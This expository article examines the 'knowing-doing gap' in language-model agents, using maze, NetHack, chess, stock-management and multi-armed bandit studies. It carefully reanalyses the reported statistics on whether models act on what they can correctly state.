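# The knowing-doing gap between stated causal knowledge and actions in language models

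## What it means to know the effects of an action and to act on that knowledge

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a given text. Developers use such models to write and, increasingly, to choose actions, such as ordering stock, running commands on a computer or steering a character through a game. When a model chooses actions, it matters whether its choices fit what it can correctly state about the situation and the effects of each choice.

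Language models sometimes don't act on what they know about the effects of an action. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a maze of nine by nine cells, with a key to collect and a goal behind a locked door. At each step the model wrote out some reasoning and then named a direction. Moving into a wall left the agent where it was. The researchers took three decisions in which the model had chosen to walk into a wall, showed it the same map again, and asked about the neighbouring cells. In all three cases it correctly reported that the direction it had chosen was blocked.

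The three cases show what researchers call the knowing-doing gap, in which a model correctly states what to do, or what an action will cause, but does not act accordingly. They were picked because they were failures, so they cannot show how common the gap is. The term came into the study of language models through tests on games such as NetHack. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) uses it in much the same sense, for models that can describe the consequences of their behaviour but fail to use that knowledge when they act.

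Some authors define the gap more broadly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes cases where a model writes down a correct algorithm but cannot execute it. That seems to be a different kind of failure, because executing an algorithm takes skill beyond knowing the steps, while avoiding a wall one has just pointed out does not. A person can explain long multiplication correctly and still make a mistake in the carrying. A calculator solves that problem, and the same text recommends a similar remedy for models, which is to hand the algorithm to an external program.

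### Seeing what goes together and knowing what an action would do

Pavements tend to be wet on days when many people carry umbrellas. Someone who has only watched the street from a window could use the umbrellas to make good predictions about the pavements. But if that person wanted wet pavements and handed out umbrellas on a dry morning, the pavements would stay dry, because rain causes both the umbrellas and the wetness, and umbrellas don't make pavements wet.

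The usual notation distinguishes the two questions. P(wet | umbrellas) is the probability of wet pavements on days when an observer sees umbrellas, and it might be 0.9. P(wet | do(umbrellas)) is the probability of wet pavements if somebody hands out umbrellas whatever the weather, which is the ordinary chance of a wet day, say 0.2. Anyone choosing an action needs the second number, because it describes an intervention rather than a correlation.

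Causal knowledge is knowledge of what would happen if an agent took an action, as opposed to knowledge of what usually occurs together. Language models' training text contains plenty of both, including explicit statements about causes, so a model may answer a causal question correctly by recalling such a statement rather than by reasoning. How the model reached its answer matters less for measuring the gap between knowing and doing than whether the answer is right for the situation and whether the action fits the answer.

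Questions about effects also differ from questions about the current state, and experiments do not always separate them. Okcu and colleagues included both kinds in their list. "Is the cell to the left a wall?" is about the state, while "If you move left now, will you hit a wall?" is about an effect. Inferring the effect from the state is very easy in a maze, but it can be most of the problem in a warehouse or a hospital.

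### Agents, policies and rationales

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers add software that gives it information, carries out the actions specified in its output, and runs it again. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a single prompt by this loop of planning and acting.

The rule by which an agent turns its situation into an action is its policy. One can write down what a policy would look like if it made full use of causal knowledge. In situation s, for each available action a, it would take the probability of every possible next situation s′, multiply it by how good that situation is, V(s′), and add up the results:

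value of a = Σ P(s′ | s, do(a)) × V(s′)

It would then pick the action with the highest total. A language model's policy need not work this way. Training shapes the model's output directly, and a habit that scored well enough in training can determine the choice without any prediction of effects. The same model can therefore contain decent predictions and a policy that doesn't use them.

Many agents write out their reasoning, called a rationale, before naming an action. Developers train reasoning models to reason at length before answering. In the maze, gpt-oss-20b typically produced about 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning to choose one of four directions. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied models that write no rationale. These models receive a list of permitted actions and return a probability for each one in a fraction of a second.

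### Three ways of finding out what a model knows

The simplest way to test whether a model knows the effects of an action is to ask it separately from the decision and mark the answer. But Okcu and colleagues point out that their questions ran as separate passes through the model and so could elicit information that played no part in the original choice. A correct answer to a single question can also overstate what the model knows. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts and found that they often misused concepts they had defined correctly.

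The rationale a model writes while deciding how to act can show what it knows, without a separate question. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) builds its test on this. Its agents managed stock for a simulated electronics importer over 26 weeks and had to explain every order in writing, while hidden problems (a congested port, a failing supplier, a jump in demand) came and went. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed congestion at the port. Some weeks later, with no stock left, it noted that 104 units were already in transit and ordered nothing, even though those units were delayed at the port it had identified as congested.

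But a rationale gives only a lower bound on knowledge, as Deb and Krishnan say, because a model may keep track of something it never mentions. The rationale may also misdescribe the process that produced the action. Researchers also have to interpret the text, and Deb and Krishnan used another language model to do this. When a second model labeled 100 sampled weeks again, the two gave exactly the same set of labels only 43% of the time. Agreement was 89% on which of the real troubles the agent had named, which is the part used in the results.

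As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a particular piece of information from them, such as whether the agent holds the key. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Probes can also miss information that the model has. On 15 maze positions, gpt-oss-20b answered every question about neighbouring walls correctly, while a probe on its activations identified the wall to the left in only 73% of cases.

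Because none of these measurements is equivalent to what the model knows, an experiment that finds a gap shows one between an action and a particular measurement of knowledge. The same decisions might show a different gap, or none, under another measurement.

### Counting answers against actions

Suppose the experimenter applies the chosen measurement to 100 decisions (the numbers are invented). The model gives the right answer about the effects of its options in 60 of them and takes the right action in 40. Each decision falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the answer and the action are right. The table gives the counts expected if right answers and right actions were statistically independent. Its last column is based on Li and colleagues' list of conclusions that their own four cells do not support.

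| Cell | Answer | Action | Count if unrelated | What the cell leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows and acts | right | right | 24 | Whether the model understood everything relevant |
| Knows only | right | wrong | 36 | Whether the failure lay purely in the choice |
| Acts only | wrong | right | 16 | Whether the wrong answer mattered |
| Neither | wrong | wrong | 24 | Whether the wrong answer caused the wrong action |

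The 24 in the top row is the expected joint rate, the share of decisions per 100 in which both answer and action would be right if the two were unrelated. It is the product of the two overall rates (0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24). The rate of right action given right knowledge is 24 out of 60 here, or 40%.

The 40% rate needs to be compared with the rate for decisions where the model did not know the effects. It acted rightly in 16 of those 40 decisions, which is also 40%, so knowing made no difference. If the overlap had been 36 instead of 24, with the same 60 right answers and 40 right actions, the rate would be 60% with knowledge (36 of 60) and 10% without it (4 of 40). The model's actions would then depend heavily on its knowledge, even though 24 decisions would still be in the "knows only" cell.

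The number of right actions alone is even weaker evidence of a gap between knowing and doing. A model that answered 40 of 100 questions correctly, and acted correctly on exactly those 40 decisions, would also score 40% on its actions, but it would have no gap because it acted wrongly only where it lacked the knowledge.

*EMBER-Bench* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) paired questions about causes with choices of action in household videos. Both answers were right in 16.3% of cases, almost exactly the 16.5% expected if the two were unrelated. Often, though, a study gives only part of the table of right and wrong answers needed for this comparison. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports a test in which a model computes scores for three options and then picks one. Its specially trained model reasoned correctly in 16.5% of steps, and both reasoned and chose correctly in 8.3%. It therefore chose correctly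 in 50.3% of the steps where its reasoning was correct (8.3/16.5), compared with 41.6% for an ordinary model of similar size. The trained model may well be better at acting on what it knows, but it could also pick the best option more often regardless of its reasoning. These percentages are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

The baseline also changes how to read the largest set of figures of this kind. Li and colleagues tested 18 systems on 19,663 decisions from simulated households, text games, customer service and other settings. They asked each system about the facts of the situation (where the agent is, whether its last action worked, whether a given action is allowed) and separately asked it to choose the next action. GPT-6.1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, got both every fact and the action right in 84.4% of cases, only the facts in 9.9%, only the action in 4.0% and neither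 in 1.7%. It had every fact right in 85% of the cases where it chose the wrong action, and the other strong systems also had every fact right in most of theirs.

GPT-6.1 acted correctly more often when it had every fact right (89.5% of cases) than when it did not (70.1%). Even so, 85% of its errors fall in the "knows only" cell, largely because it misread so few cases. It had every fact right in 94% of all cases, so if facts and actions were unrelated, about 94% of its errors would have fallen in that cell, rather than 85%.

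### When "knows only" is not a gap

Comparing the two rates is better than using a single rate, but it can still mislead, because the decisions where a model has the relevant knowledge may be harder or easier than the ones where it doesn't. In Deb and Krishnan's study, when a real problem was under way, the agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of stock in 34% of the weeks when it had named the problem and 19% of the weeks when it had missed it. The other three models showed the same pattern. The correct diagnoses probably didn't cause the shortages. Problems severe enough to notice are also severe enough to strain the stock, and some of the shortages resulted from orders placed weeks earlier.

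The question may also leave out something the decision needs. An agent can know where it is standing and what it is holding, and have no idea which cupboard the cup is in. Li and colleagues give an exact test for this. Take the group S of all situations that share the same goal, rules and correct answers, and for each situation s let G(s) be the set of right actions. The questions are sufficient only if at least one action is right in every situation in the group:

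⋂ G(s) ≠ ∅, taken over all s in S

If no action passes, a model could answer every question correctly and still have to guess how to act, so a wrong action would not show that it had ignored what it knew.

They then built 1,200 decisions that pass the test. Each gave the model four rules, an instruction to apply the first one whose condition held, and a record of events from which it could work out which conditions held. JEV, one of the fast systems that write no text, answered nearly all the questions about the conditions correctly. It chose the right action every time when given just those facts, but only 79% of the time when given the record of events. In almost all its errors, it had every relevant fact right when asked. This is one of the clearest knowing-doing gaps anyone has measured, though the knowledge concerns conditions and rules more than the effects of actions. GPT-6.1 made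 86 errors on the same decisions and had all the relevant facts right in only 26 of them, so most of its errors came from misreading the record.

Lastly, an action marked wrong may not be an error. Li and colleagues replayed the actions marked wrong in three of their simulators and found that between 5% and 42% were as good as the actions marked correct, depending on the system and the simulator. For strong models, this can account for nearly all of the apparent gap between knowing and doing. In one text game, when GPT-6.1 had every fact right but its action was marked wrong, the action was not an error in 96% of cases.

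A convincing case of a knowing-doing gap needs a question that tests the knowledge the decision requires, a fair standard for the right action, and a comparison with decisions where the model lacked that knowledge. Few studies have all three. These requirements matter because people often assume that an agent that better understands the effects of its actions will pursue its goal more dependably. Theorems about causal models concern what an agent must know to do well. They leave open how the agent will use that knowledge, and whether having more of it makes the agent more reliable at reaching its goal.

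## NetHack agents that know which moves are fatal

NetHack is a 1987 game in which the player goes down through a dungeon to fetch an amulet and carry it back to the surface. The program generates new levels for each game and draws them in letters and symbols. One careless action can kill the player, and death is permanent. A win can take hundreds of thousands of steps, and people usually need years to master the game. Players write about it at length online, so the training text of language models probably contains many warnings about what kills the player.

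*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2024) tested language models as agents in six games, of which NetHack was the hardest. At each step the model received a description of its surroundings, a map drawn in characters, and the character's statistics and possessions. The prompt also included the last 16 observations, a list of possible actions with a short description of each, and the instruction to get as far as possible. The model replied with one action. If the reply wasn't a valid action, the software substituted a default such as waiting or moving north, so if the character died from eating something or going up a staircase, the model had chosen that action.

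The researchers scored progress with records of games played by people. For each dungeon level, and for each experience level (a measure of how strong the character has become), they worked out how often a player who got that far went on to win. An agent's progress is the larger of the two numbers it earned:

progress = max{ P(win | dungeon level reached), P(win | experience level reached) }

The starting levels count as 0% and winning as 100%. Because the scores are observational probabilities, and people who reach a deep level tend to be good players, an agent that ran down every staircase would get the same credit as those players without being as likely to win. None of the agents got far enough for this to make much difference. Each model played five games. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview had the best average, 1.57%, and seven of the 13 models scored zero. The best single game ended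 on dungeon level 3, out of about 50.

### Five questions about ways to lose

Paglieri and colleagues read through the games and found agents losing through mistakes that the same models could describe. Many agents climbed the stairs out of the first level soon after starting, which ends the game. When asked in a separate conversation, the models said that this was fatal and should be avoided. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, often died from eating rotten food, though it called this very dangerous when asked.

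The researchers then wrote five questions about eating rotten food, overeating, taking the stairs up from level 1, using a wand of invisibility, and praying to an angered god. (According to NetHackWiki, the players' reference site, the god's response ranges from taking away an experience level to a fatal bolt of lightning.) For each question, they gave each model three grades by hand: whether its answer matched the facts on the wiki, whether it concluded that a player should avoid the behaviour, and whether the agent avoided it in its games.

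The table gives the conclusion first and the behaviour second. "Right" and "avoided" include partial marks, and "no case" means the situation never came up in play. Google makes the Gemini models and Meta makes the Llama models.

| Model | Rotten food | Overeating | Stairs on level 1 | Invisibility wand | Angered god |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right, failed | right, avoided | right, failed | right, no case | right, avoided |
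| GPT-4o mini | right, failed | right, avoided | right, avoided | right, no case | right, no case |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | right, avoided | wrong, avoided | wrong, failed | wrong, no case | right, no case |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | right, avoided | right, avoided | wrong, failed | right, no case | right, no case |
| Llama 3.1 70B | right, failed | wrong, failed | wrong, failed | right, failed | right, failed |
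| Llama 3.2 11B | right, failed | wrong, failed | wrong, failed | right, no case | right, no case |
| Llama 3.2 90B | right, failed | right, avoided | right, failed | right, no case | right, no case |

GPT-4o is the clearest example of a knowing-doing gap. Its facts and conclusions were at least partly right on all five questions, but in play it still ate rotten food and left by the stairs. Gemini 1.5 Flash did nearly the opposite. It got the facts about rotten food wrong, but it concluded that a player should avoid rotten food and did so in play. It got both the facts and the conclusion about overeating wrong, but still avoided overeating.

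Paglieri and colleagues conclude that the models generally understand which mistakes to avoid but struggle to use that knowledge consistently. The table supports this only weakly. The situation arose in 24 of the 35 cells. The model had drawn the right conclusion in 17 of these, and it avoided the mistake in eight of the 17 (47%). It had drawn the wrong conclusion in the other seven, and it avoided the mistake in one of them (14%). The models did better where they had the knowledge, but with numbers this small, chance alone would produce at least as large a difference in that direction about 15% of the time.

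The grades are also coarse. Each behaviour mark sums up a handful of games, without a count of how many times the agent faced the danger. All five questions are about things a player should avoid, so a model that called everything in NetHack dangerous would have got every conclusion right. There are signs of this in seven cells, where the model reached the right conclusion from wrong facts. A few questions about harmless actions would have shown how much of the apparent knowledge was general caution.

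### Whether the model can tell that the danger is present

In nine of the 24 cells, the model reached the right conclusion but failed in play, and five of those nine are about rotten food. All seven models concluded that a player should avoid it, but only the two Gemini models avoided it in play. However, the question stated that the food was rotten, which is information the models don't get in the game.

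Suppose, to keep things simple, that only rotten food does any harm. Then the chance that a meal will hurt the player, given what is on the screen, is

P(harm | do(eat), screen) = P(rotten | screen) × P(harm | do(eat), rotten)

The questionnaire tests the last factor, but a player also needs the one before it, and the screen shows little about that. According to NetHackWiki, players don't find out that food is rotten until they eat it, and most ordinary items have a one in seven chance of being rotten. Someone who knew all this and ate five such items would still have a 54% chance of eating at least one that was rotten (1 − (6/7)^5). Players can't avoid the risk by never eating, because the character would eventually starve.

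Old corpses are more dangerous than ordinary rotten food because they can cause fatal food poisoning. Careful players usually reduce this risk by eating only what they have just killed. That requires remembering when the monster died, since the game doesn't show a corpse's age, and these agents could look back over only 16 observations. An agent might therefore know that old meat can kill but be unable to tell that the meat in front of it was old. The results in the rotten-food column probably reflect this memory limit more than models ignoring what they know.

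The failures on the stairs are harder to explain away, because the agent saw the dungeon level at every step and the list of actions described "up" as going up a staircase. Six of the seven models failed here. Four of them had also answered wrongly when asked, so ignorance could explain their failures. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B had answered correctly but went up anyway. The seventh model, the smaller GPT-4o mini, answered correctly and stayed in the dungeon.

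Even the question about the stairs left out a step that the agent had to work out for itself. It asked about leaving the dungeon, while the agent had to recognize that going up from this particular level meant leaving. Whether failing to make that connection counts as a knowing-doing gap is partly a matter of definition, since everything needed was on the screen. The distinction matters in practice because a reminder in the prompt should help a model that hasn't made the connection, but do little for one that has made it and climbs anyway. Paglieri and colleagues report that agents died from overeating although the prompt advised against it. However, the prompt's tip next to the "eat" action was only to replenish food when hungry, and the two models marked as failing on this had both drawn the wrong conclusion about overeating.

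Without the rotten-food column, 17 cells remain. The models avoided the mistake in six of the ten where they had drawn the right conclusion, and in one of the seven where they hadn't. The other four of those ten show an apparent gap. Two involve the stairs, and two come from Llama 3.1 70B, which failed on the wand and the angered god as it did on everything else. This is much less evidence for the claim than the description of agents dying from dangers they could name suggests.

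The models could also explain themselves in the questionnaire, while in the game most of them had to name an action straight away. The one reasoning model in the study, o1-preview, made the most progress in NetHack, but it isn't among the seven models in the questionnaire table, so we can't tell from its score whether thinking before acting closes the gap or just improves play in general.

To distinguish between these explanations, one could save the screen from just before a fatal move, show it to the model again, and ask what its chosen move would do, as Okcu and colleagues did with their maze. The NetHack questions included no game state. Later work on household tasks pairs questions with choices more carefully.

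### Knowing about chess and playing it

A month after BALROG, Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2024) described the same gap in chess in *LMAct*. They wrote that leading models showed detailed expert knowledge of the game when asked about it but played badly, though they tested only the play. The models faced the weakest version of the chess program Stockfish, which the researchers weakened further by letting it examine only one position per move. The models still lost almost every game, and they often proposed illegal moves even when the prompt listed the legal ones.

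Losing at chess is poor evidence that a model ignores effects it knows about. A player can know the openings and the principles of good play without knowing which of 30 legal moves is best, because finding out means working through the replies to each. Ruoss and colleagues call the missing skill "know-how", a term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, and a questionnaire about chess would not measure it.

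Tic-tac-toe is a fairer test because a player can work out what every move leads to. OpenAI's o1 models reached expert level against a random opponent when they saw the board as text, though two of them needed 256 example games to do so. The other models barely did better than random play. They rarely made illegal moves, so their low scores came from choosing bad legal moves. Later studies have tried to improve tic-tac-toe play through training.

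Here, too, the models may not have recognised the situation. The instructions were the same for every game and didn't explain the rules, and the models never saw their scores. They had to work out from a grid and some examples that they were playing tic-tac-toe and were supposed to win. Ruoss and colleagues ask whether models have the ability but misunderstand the task, or whether there is a more fundamental problem. The example games, up to 512 in some tasks, were meant to make the task clear, but in most cases they made little difference.

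As a control, the researchers showed each model one complete game and then put it in exactly the same game, where it could succeed by copying the moves. All the models except o1-mini did well, which rules out the explanation that the others failed elsewhere because they couldn't read a record of play or answer in the right format. It doesn't show that they understood the aim, since they could copy the moves without knowing it. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether the models failed to grasp the task from the examples or had trouble using such long prompts.

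Their results on the Atari game Phoenix suggest that a habit of repetition could also override knowledge. The models tended to repeat their previous action, but in Phoenix holding down the fire button fires only one shot. Every model scored below an agent that pressed buttons at random. However, nobody in this study asked the models what holding down the button would do.

### Newer models

All of these models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. Paglieri and colleagues' public leaderboard ranks models by the average percentage of the games they complete. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports results from that leaderboard on its *BALROG* page. The ranking doesn't include the five questions, so a newer model could climb it by reading maps better or planning further ahead, and its score wouldn't show whether it had stopped doing things it knew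 to be fatal.

More recent evidence comes from the card game *Earthborne Rangers*. Epoch AI tested three 2026 models on it, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the basic version, each agent played ten times and kept its own notes. In another version, the agents received detailed information about the game and all the tactical and strategic advice an experienced player could think of. The advice raised scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21, depending on the model, but all three stayed well below the human expert's score of 20. Missing knowledge is a less likely explanation for this shortfall when the advice is in the prompt, though an agent still has to work out which of the general advice applies to the cards on the table.

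## A bandit test in which the model computes the best choice and picks another

A NetHack agent's failures are hard to interpret because the agent must recognise a danger before it can use what it knows about that danger. Schmied and colleagues looked for the same gap between knowledge and action in a game with almost nothing to recognise. The player sees a row of coloured buttons, each press earns a reward, and the aim is to earn as much as possible in 50 presses.

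This is a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in statistics named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). Each button, or arm, gives a random reward that varies around a fixed average the player doesn't know. Pressing a button reveals only that button's reward, so the player has to try unfamiliar buttons to learn whether they are better than the current favourite. This is called exploration, and it may mean a smaller reward now. Researchers usually score a player by regret, which here means the difference between the best button's average reward and the chosen button's, added up over all presses.

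In a bandit, unlike in the umbrella example, no hidden cause affects both the player's choice and the reward, so the average reward from past presses of a button is a fair estimate of the reward from pressing it again. The game requires about the simplest kind of causal knowledge.

### The upper-confidence-bound rule

A good player weighs a button's past rewards against how little those few presses reveal. The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, does this with one number per button. In the form that Schmied and colleagues use, the number is an average plus a bonus:

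value of a = (total reward from a) / N(a) + α × √(log t / N(a))

N(a) is the number of times the player has pressed button a, t is the number of steps so far, and α sets the weight of the bonus. At each step the player presses the button with the highest value. A button's bonus shrinks as the player presses it more often.

Suppose there are five buttons and the player has pressed a button ten times but never the orange one. With α = 1 and invented rewards, the values are as follows.

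| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 5 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.48 |
| Blue | 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| Red | 1 | 0.20 | 1.52 | 1.72 |
| Yellow | 1 | −0.60 | 1.52 | 0.92 |
| Orange | 0 | none | infinite | infinite |

Green has the best average, but red has a higher value because it has been pressed only once, so its usual reward is more uncertain. Orange has the highest value because it has never been pressed, and dividing by zero presses makes its bonus infinite. Anyone following the rule therefore tries every button once before comparing them. If orange then gives a reward of 0.1, its value drops to 1.65 and the player moves on to red, whose value is now 1.75.

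### Writing out the values and then choosing

Schmied and colleagues gave this rule to Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They prompted it to write down the UCB rule, compute the value of every button, approximating if necessary, and choose according to the result. The model played 64 bandits for 50 steps each, or 3,200 decisions in total, and could write up to 2,048 tokens before each decision. They left out the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions because those struggled with the calculation.

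To measure "knowing", the researchers recomputed each button's true value from the record of presses. They counted a rationale as correct if the same button had the highest value in both calculations, even if the numbers differed, because the model often got logarithms and square roots slightly wrong.

To measure "doing", they labeled each action "optimal" if it had the highest value of all, "greedy" if it had the highest value only among the buttons already tried, and "other" if it was neither. In the example above, orange is optimal and red is greedy. Green counts as "other", although many people would call pressing it the greedy choice.

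The paper's main text reports that 87% of the rationales were correct, but that even when the rationale was correct, the model chose the greedy action (58%) more often than the optimal one (21%). The introduction gives 64% for the greedy actions, and a later passage gives 89% for the correct rationales. The full breakdown in the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, resolves most of these discrepancies.

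| Rationale | Greedy | Optimal | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% | 90.3% |
| Wrong | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The six cells add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so each is a share of all steps. Correct rationales followed by a greedy action therefore make up 58% of all steps, though the text presents this figure as a share of correct rationales. The greedy action followed 58.1/90.3, or 64%, of correct rationales, which is the figure in the introduction, and the optimal action followed 24%. The top row sums to 90.3%, which matches neither 87% nor 89%, but all three figures mean that roughly nine in ten rationales were correct.

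The model chose the optimal action 6% of the time after a wrong rationale (0.6/9.8) and 24% of the time after a correct one. Its choices were therefore somewhat related to its calculations, but it still failed to follow a correct calculation about three times in four.

The paper prints one of these failures in full. After 11 presses, all blue or green, the model gave blue a value of 1.17, green 1.47 and every other button infinity, with the remark "We'll explore these later". It then wrote that green had the highest value, and pressed it. In its closing explanation, it wrote that the untried buttons were "highly prioritized for exploration" but that green's value was high enough to justify another try.

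In this example the model acted on its rationale's conclusion about which value was highest, but that conclusion contradicted the values listed in the same rationale. The grading treats the list as the model's knowledge and the false conclusion as part of its failure to act. One could equally describe the output as a reasoning error that the model then acted on. Counting how often the model names the wrong button in its rationale before choosing it would show which description fits most of the failures.

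Unclear instructions probably aren't the cause. In preliminary experiments, Schmied and colleagues tried stronger wording, told the model to put untried buttons first, and explained that an infinite value always beats a finite one. The results stayed much the same.

### What one neglected button does to the score

An action can count as greedy only while some button is untried. Once the player has tried every button, the best one tried is the best one overall, and pressing it counts as optimal. The two greedy cells add up to 65% of all steps, so some button was still untried in at least that share of steps.

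This makes the headline figure sensitive to a single omission. A player with ten buttons could try nine of them in the first nine steps, never press the tenth, and otherwise follow the rule perfectly. If pressing any untried button counts as optimal, 9 of the player's 50 actions are optimal and 41 (82%) are greedy. If the player instead pressed the tenth button at step ten and still followed the rule, all 50 actions would be optimal. Without that press, the greedy share would rise to 91% in a 100-step game, with no change in the player's behaviour.

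The 58% is still fair as a count of steps, since at each one the model recalculated the values, found that an untried button had the highest, and pressed a different one. But the thousands of failures are not independent, because the prompt barely changes between steps and a model that neglected a button once is likely to neglect it again for the same reason. The number of buttons left untried at the end of each game would better measure how widespread the problem is.

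The figure is also a poor measure of lost reward. In these bandits the buttons' average rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten buttons gives about 1.54 per press on average, and the best of nine about 1.49. Leaving one button untried therefore lowers the average reward by around 0.05 per press, although the score records a failure almost every time.

The 87% needs a similar correction. While a button is untried, a rationale is correct as long as it gives that button an infinite value, which only requires noticing that the button has been pressed zero times. In the printed example, the model gave green's average as 0.92 instead of 0.79 and also got blue's value wrong (it should have been about 1.58), but neither mistake affected the grade. The model clearly knew that UCB puts untried buttons first, but most of the correct rationales may show little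 more than that.

The version of the test in *PaperGuide* fits this reading. With only three buttons, a player would soon have tried them all and would then need the arithmetic. Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary model in that comparison, identified the best button in 13.7% of steps, while a random guess would be right in a third. Many of its rationales presumably contained no usable values. It is also a much smaller model than Gemma 2 27B, so the number of buttons can't be the only cause. When its reasoning was correct, it chose correctly 41.6% of the time, not far above the 33% that random pressing would give.

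### How many buttons the models try

Schmied and colleagues also let the models play without telling them to follow UCB, and measured the share of buttons they tried. With ten buttons, when the models wrote a rationale, Gemma 2 2B tried 40% of the buttons in 50 steps, and the 9B and 27B models tried 65%. Without a rationale, all three tried only about 25%. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%.

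Someone pressing at random would almost certainly try all ten buttons in 50 steps, or about 92% of the buttons when there were 20. The models tried far fewer because they began favouring one button early. Their coverage hardly grew after the first ten steps, and it stayed flat when the researchers extended the game to 100 steps for the smallest and largest models. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models showed the same pattern. With 20 buttons, the best Llama 3 model tried 65% of them and the best Qwen2.5 model tried 35%.

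Larger models did not reliably explore more. Qwen2.5 7B tried more of the ten buttons than Qwen2.5 14B. The names of the options made a large difference. With numbers instead of colours, Gemma 2 27B tried almost 90% of ten options, up from 65%, and 60% of 20 options, up from 45%. Numbers may make it easier to notice which option is missing, or they may suggest counting through the list. In either case, the colour results partly reflect how the game presents the options rather than a fixed reluctance to explore.

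These coverage figures help to explain the UCB test, in which the model showed the same tendency right after writing that the untried buttons had the highest value. They don't measure a knowing-doing gap by themselves, because a model that didn't know untried buttons were worth pressing would produce the same numbers.

### Repeating the most frequent button

Smaller models also show what Schmied and colleagues call frequency bias, which means they repeat the action that occurs most often in the record, regardless of what it earned. To measure this, the researchers had a random player press buttons two to ten times. They then repeated the last press up to 100 times in the record and calculated how likely the model was to choose each of the ten buttons next. They labeled a choice "frequent" only if another button in the record shown to the model had earned more.

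Gemma 2 2B copied the frequent choice 96% of the time and became more certain of it as the repetitions increased. The 27B model copied it 14% of the time, and repetition made it less certain. It was still greedy, usually choosing the button with the best rewards. Training on rewards reduced the 2B model's copying but did not eliminate it.

Schmied and colleagues first suggested that frequency bias came from pre-training, in which a model learns to continue text. In the 2026 version they added that limited ability might also be responsible. The wording of the task could also contribute. The record ends with the question "What do you predict next?", and after 100 presses of the blue button, blue is a sensible prediction. A model that took the question literally would look heavily biased. Nobody asked the 2B model which button had given the best rewards, so its 96% shows that it failed to use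 information in the prompt, but not that it had worked out the better choice and ignored it. The repeated button presses in the Atari game Phoenix also don't show whether the model had worked out a better choice.

### How much this reveals about causal knowledge

A UCB value adds a bonus to a button's average reward to make the player explore. The average is a forecast of what a press will earn, but the UCB value is not, and an infinite value for an untried button means only that the rule picks it first. A model can compute these values correctly without understanding why exploring helps. The test shows that Gemma 2 27B did not carry out a procedure it had just written down. This is a knowing-doing gap in the sense that the model knew what to do, but it is a weak example of a model foreseeing an effect and disregarding it.

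Deb and Krishnan raise a related objection that earlier measurements of the gap use decisions whose right answer follows from a formula. In their stock-keeping task, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 named 84–88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week of their start. Yet two of the four ended with higher costs than a simple ordering rule that used no signs of trouble. Something like the gap therefore also appears in newer models and in tasks without a formula, although deciding how to respond to a blocked port takes more skill than choosing the top-ranked option in a bandit test.

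A separate problem for the coverage results is that, as Schmied and colleagues acknowledge, 50 steps are too few for 20 buttons. With 20 buttons, the 9B and 27B models ended with less regret than UCB, which was supposed to mark the upper limit on performance. To see roughly why, suppose a single press revealed a button's true average. Trying all 20 buttons would use up 20 steps at an average reward of zero and leave 30 steps at about 1.87, for a total of 56. Trying nine buttons, the 45% that the largest models managed, would leave 41 steps at about 1.49, for a total of 61. The best number to try would be 11 or 12, for a total of about 62.

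With 20 buttons, play that looked greedy was close to good play. With ten, the same calculation favours trying them all, which earns a total of about 62, compared with 57 for stopping at six or seven. A model can therefore have low regret in a short game because it happened to stop exploring at a good time. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) similarly examines whether lower average regret means that models trained on bandits have learned a robust way to explore. The model's departures from the rule in the UCB test were still errors, because the prompt told it to follow the rule whether or not that was the best way to earn rewards.

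Schmied and colleagues also had the models press every button once before choosing freely. This "try-all" opening reduced regret more than the other methods they compared, including asking the model to check its own answer and giving it a summary of past rewards. In the ten-button game, Gemma 2 27B almost matched UCB with this opening.

So the models could use rewards once they had seen them, but they failed to seek out the information. This fits the UCB test, where the model passed over an untried button every time it acted greedily. The gap is therefore narrower than "knows but doesn't act" suggests. In these games, Gemma 2 27B acted reasonably well on what it knew about the effects of particular buttons, but poorly on the knowledge that some effects were still unknown.

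### GPT-4 and the trouble with judging single steps

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) had already found that models explore poorly. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandits whose buttons paid either 1 or 0. In the main version, the best of five buttons paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. Only GPT-4 explored well, and only with one of the many prompts tested. That prompt included a hint to explore, a request to reason first, and a summary of how often each button had been pressed and its average payout.

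In five of ten 100-step games with the most basic prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half. UCB did the same in 2% of its runs. A player who has stopped pressing the best button can't find out that it is the best, so more steps would not help, and a 500-step test confirmed this.

The summary seems to have mattered because it spared the model some arithmetic. In games of 200 steps, GPT-4 with the successful prompt lost track of the best button in this way in 3% of runs. When the researchers replaced the summary with the raw record, the figure rose to 12%. Some of the apparent reluctance to explore may therefore be difficulty keeping count, which is a lack of knowledge rather than a failure to use it.

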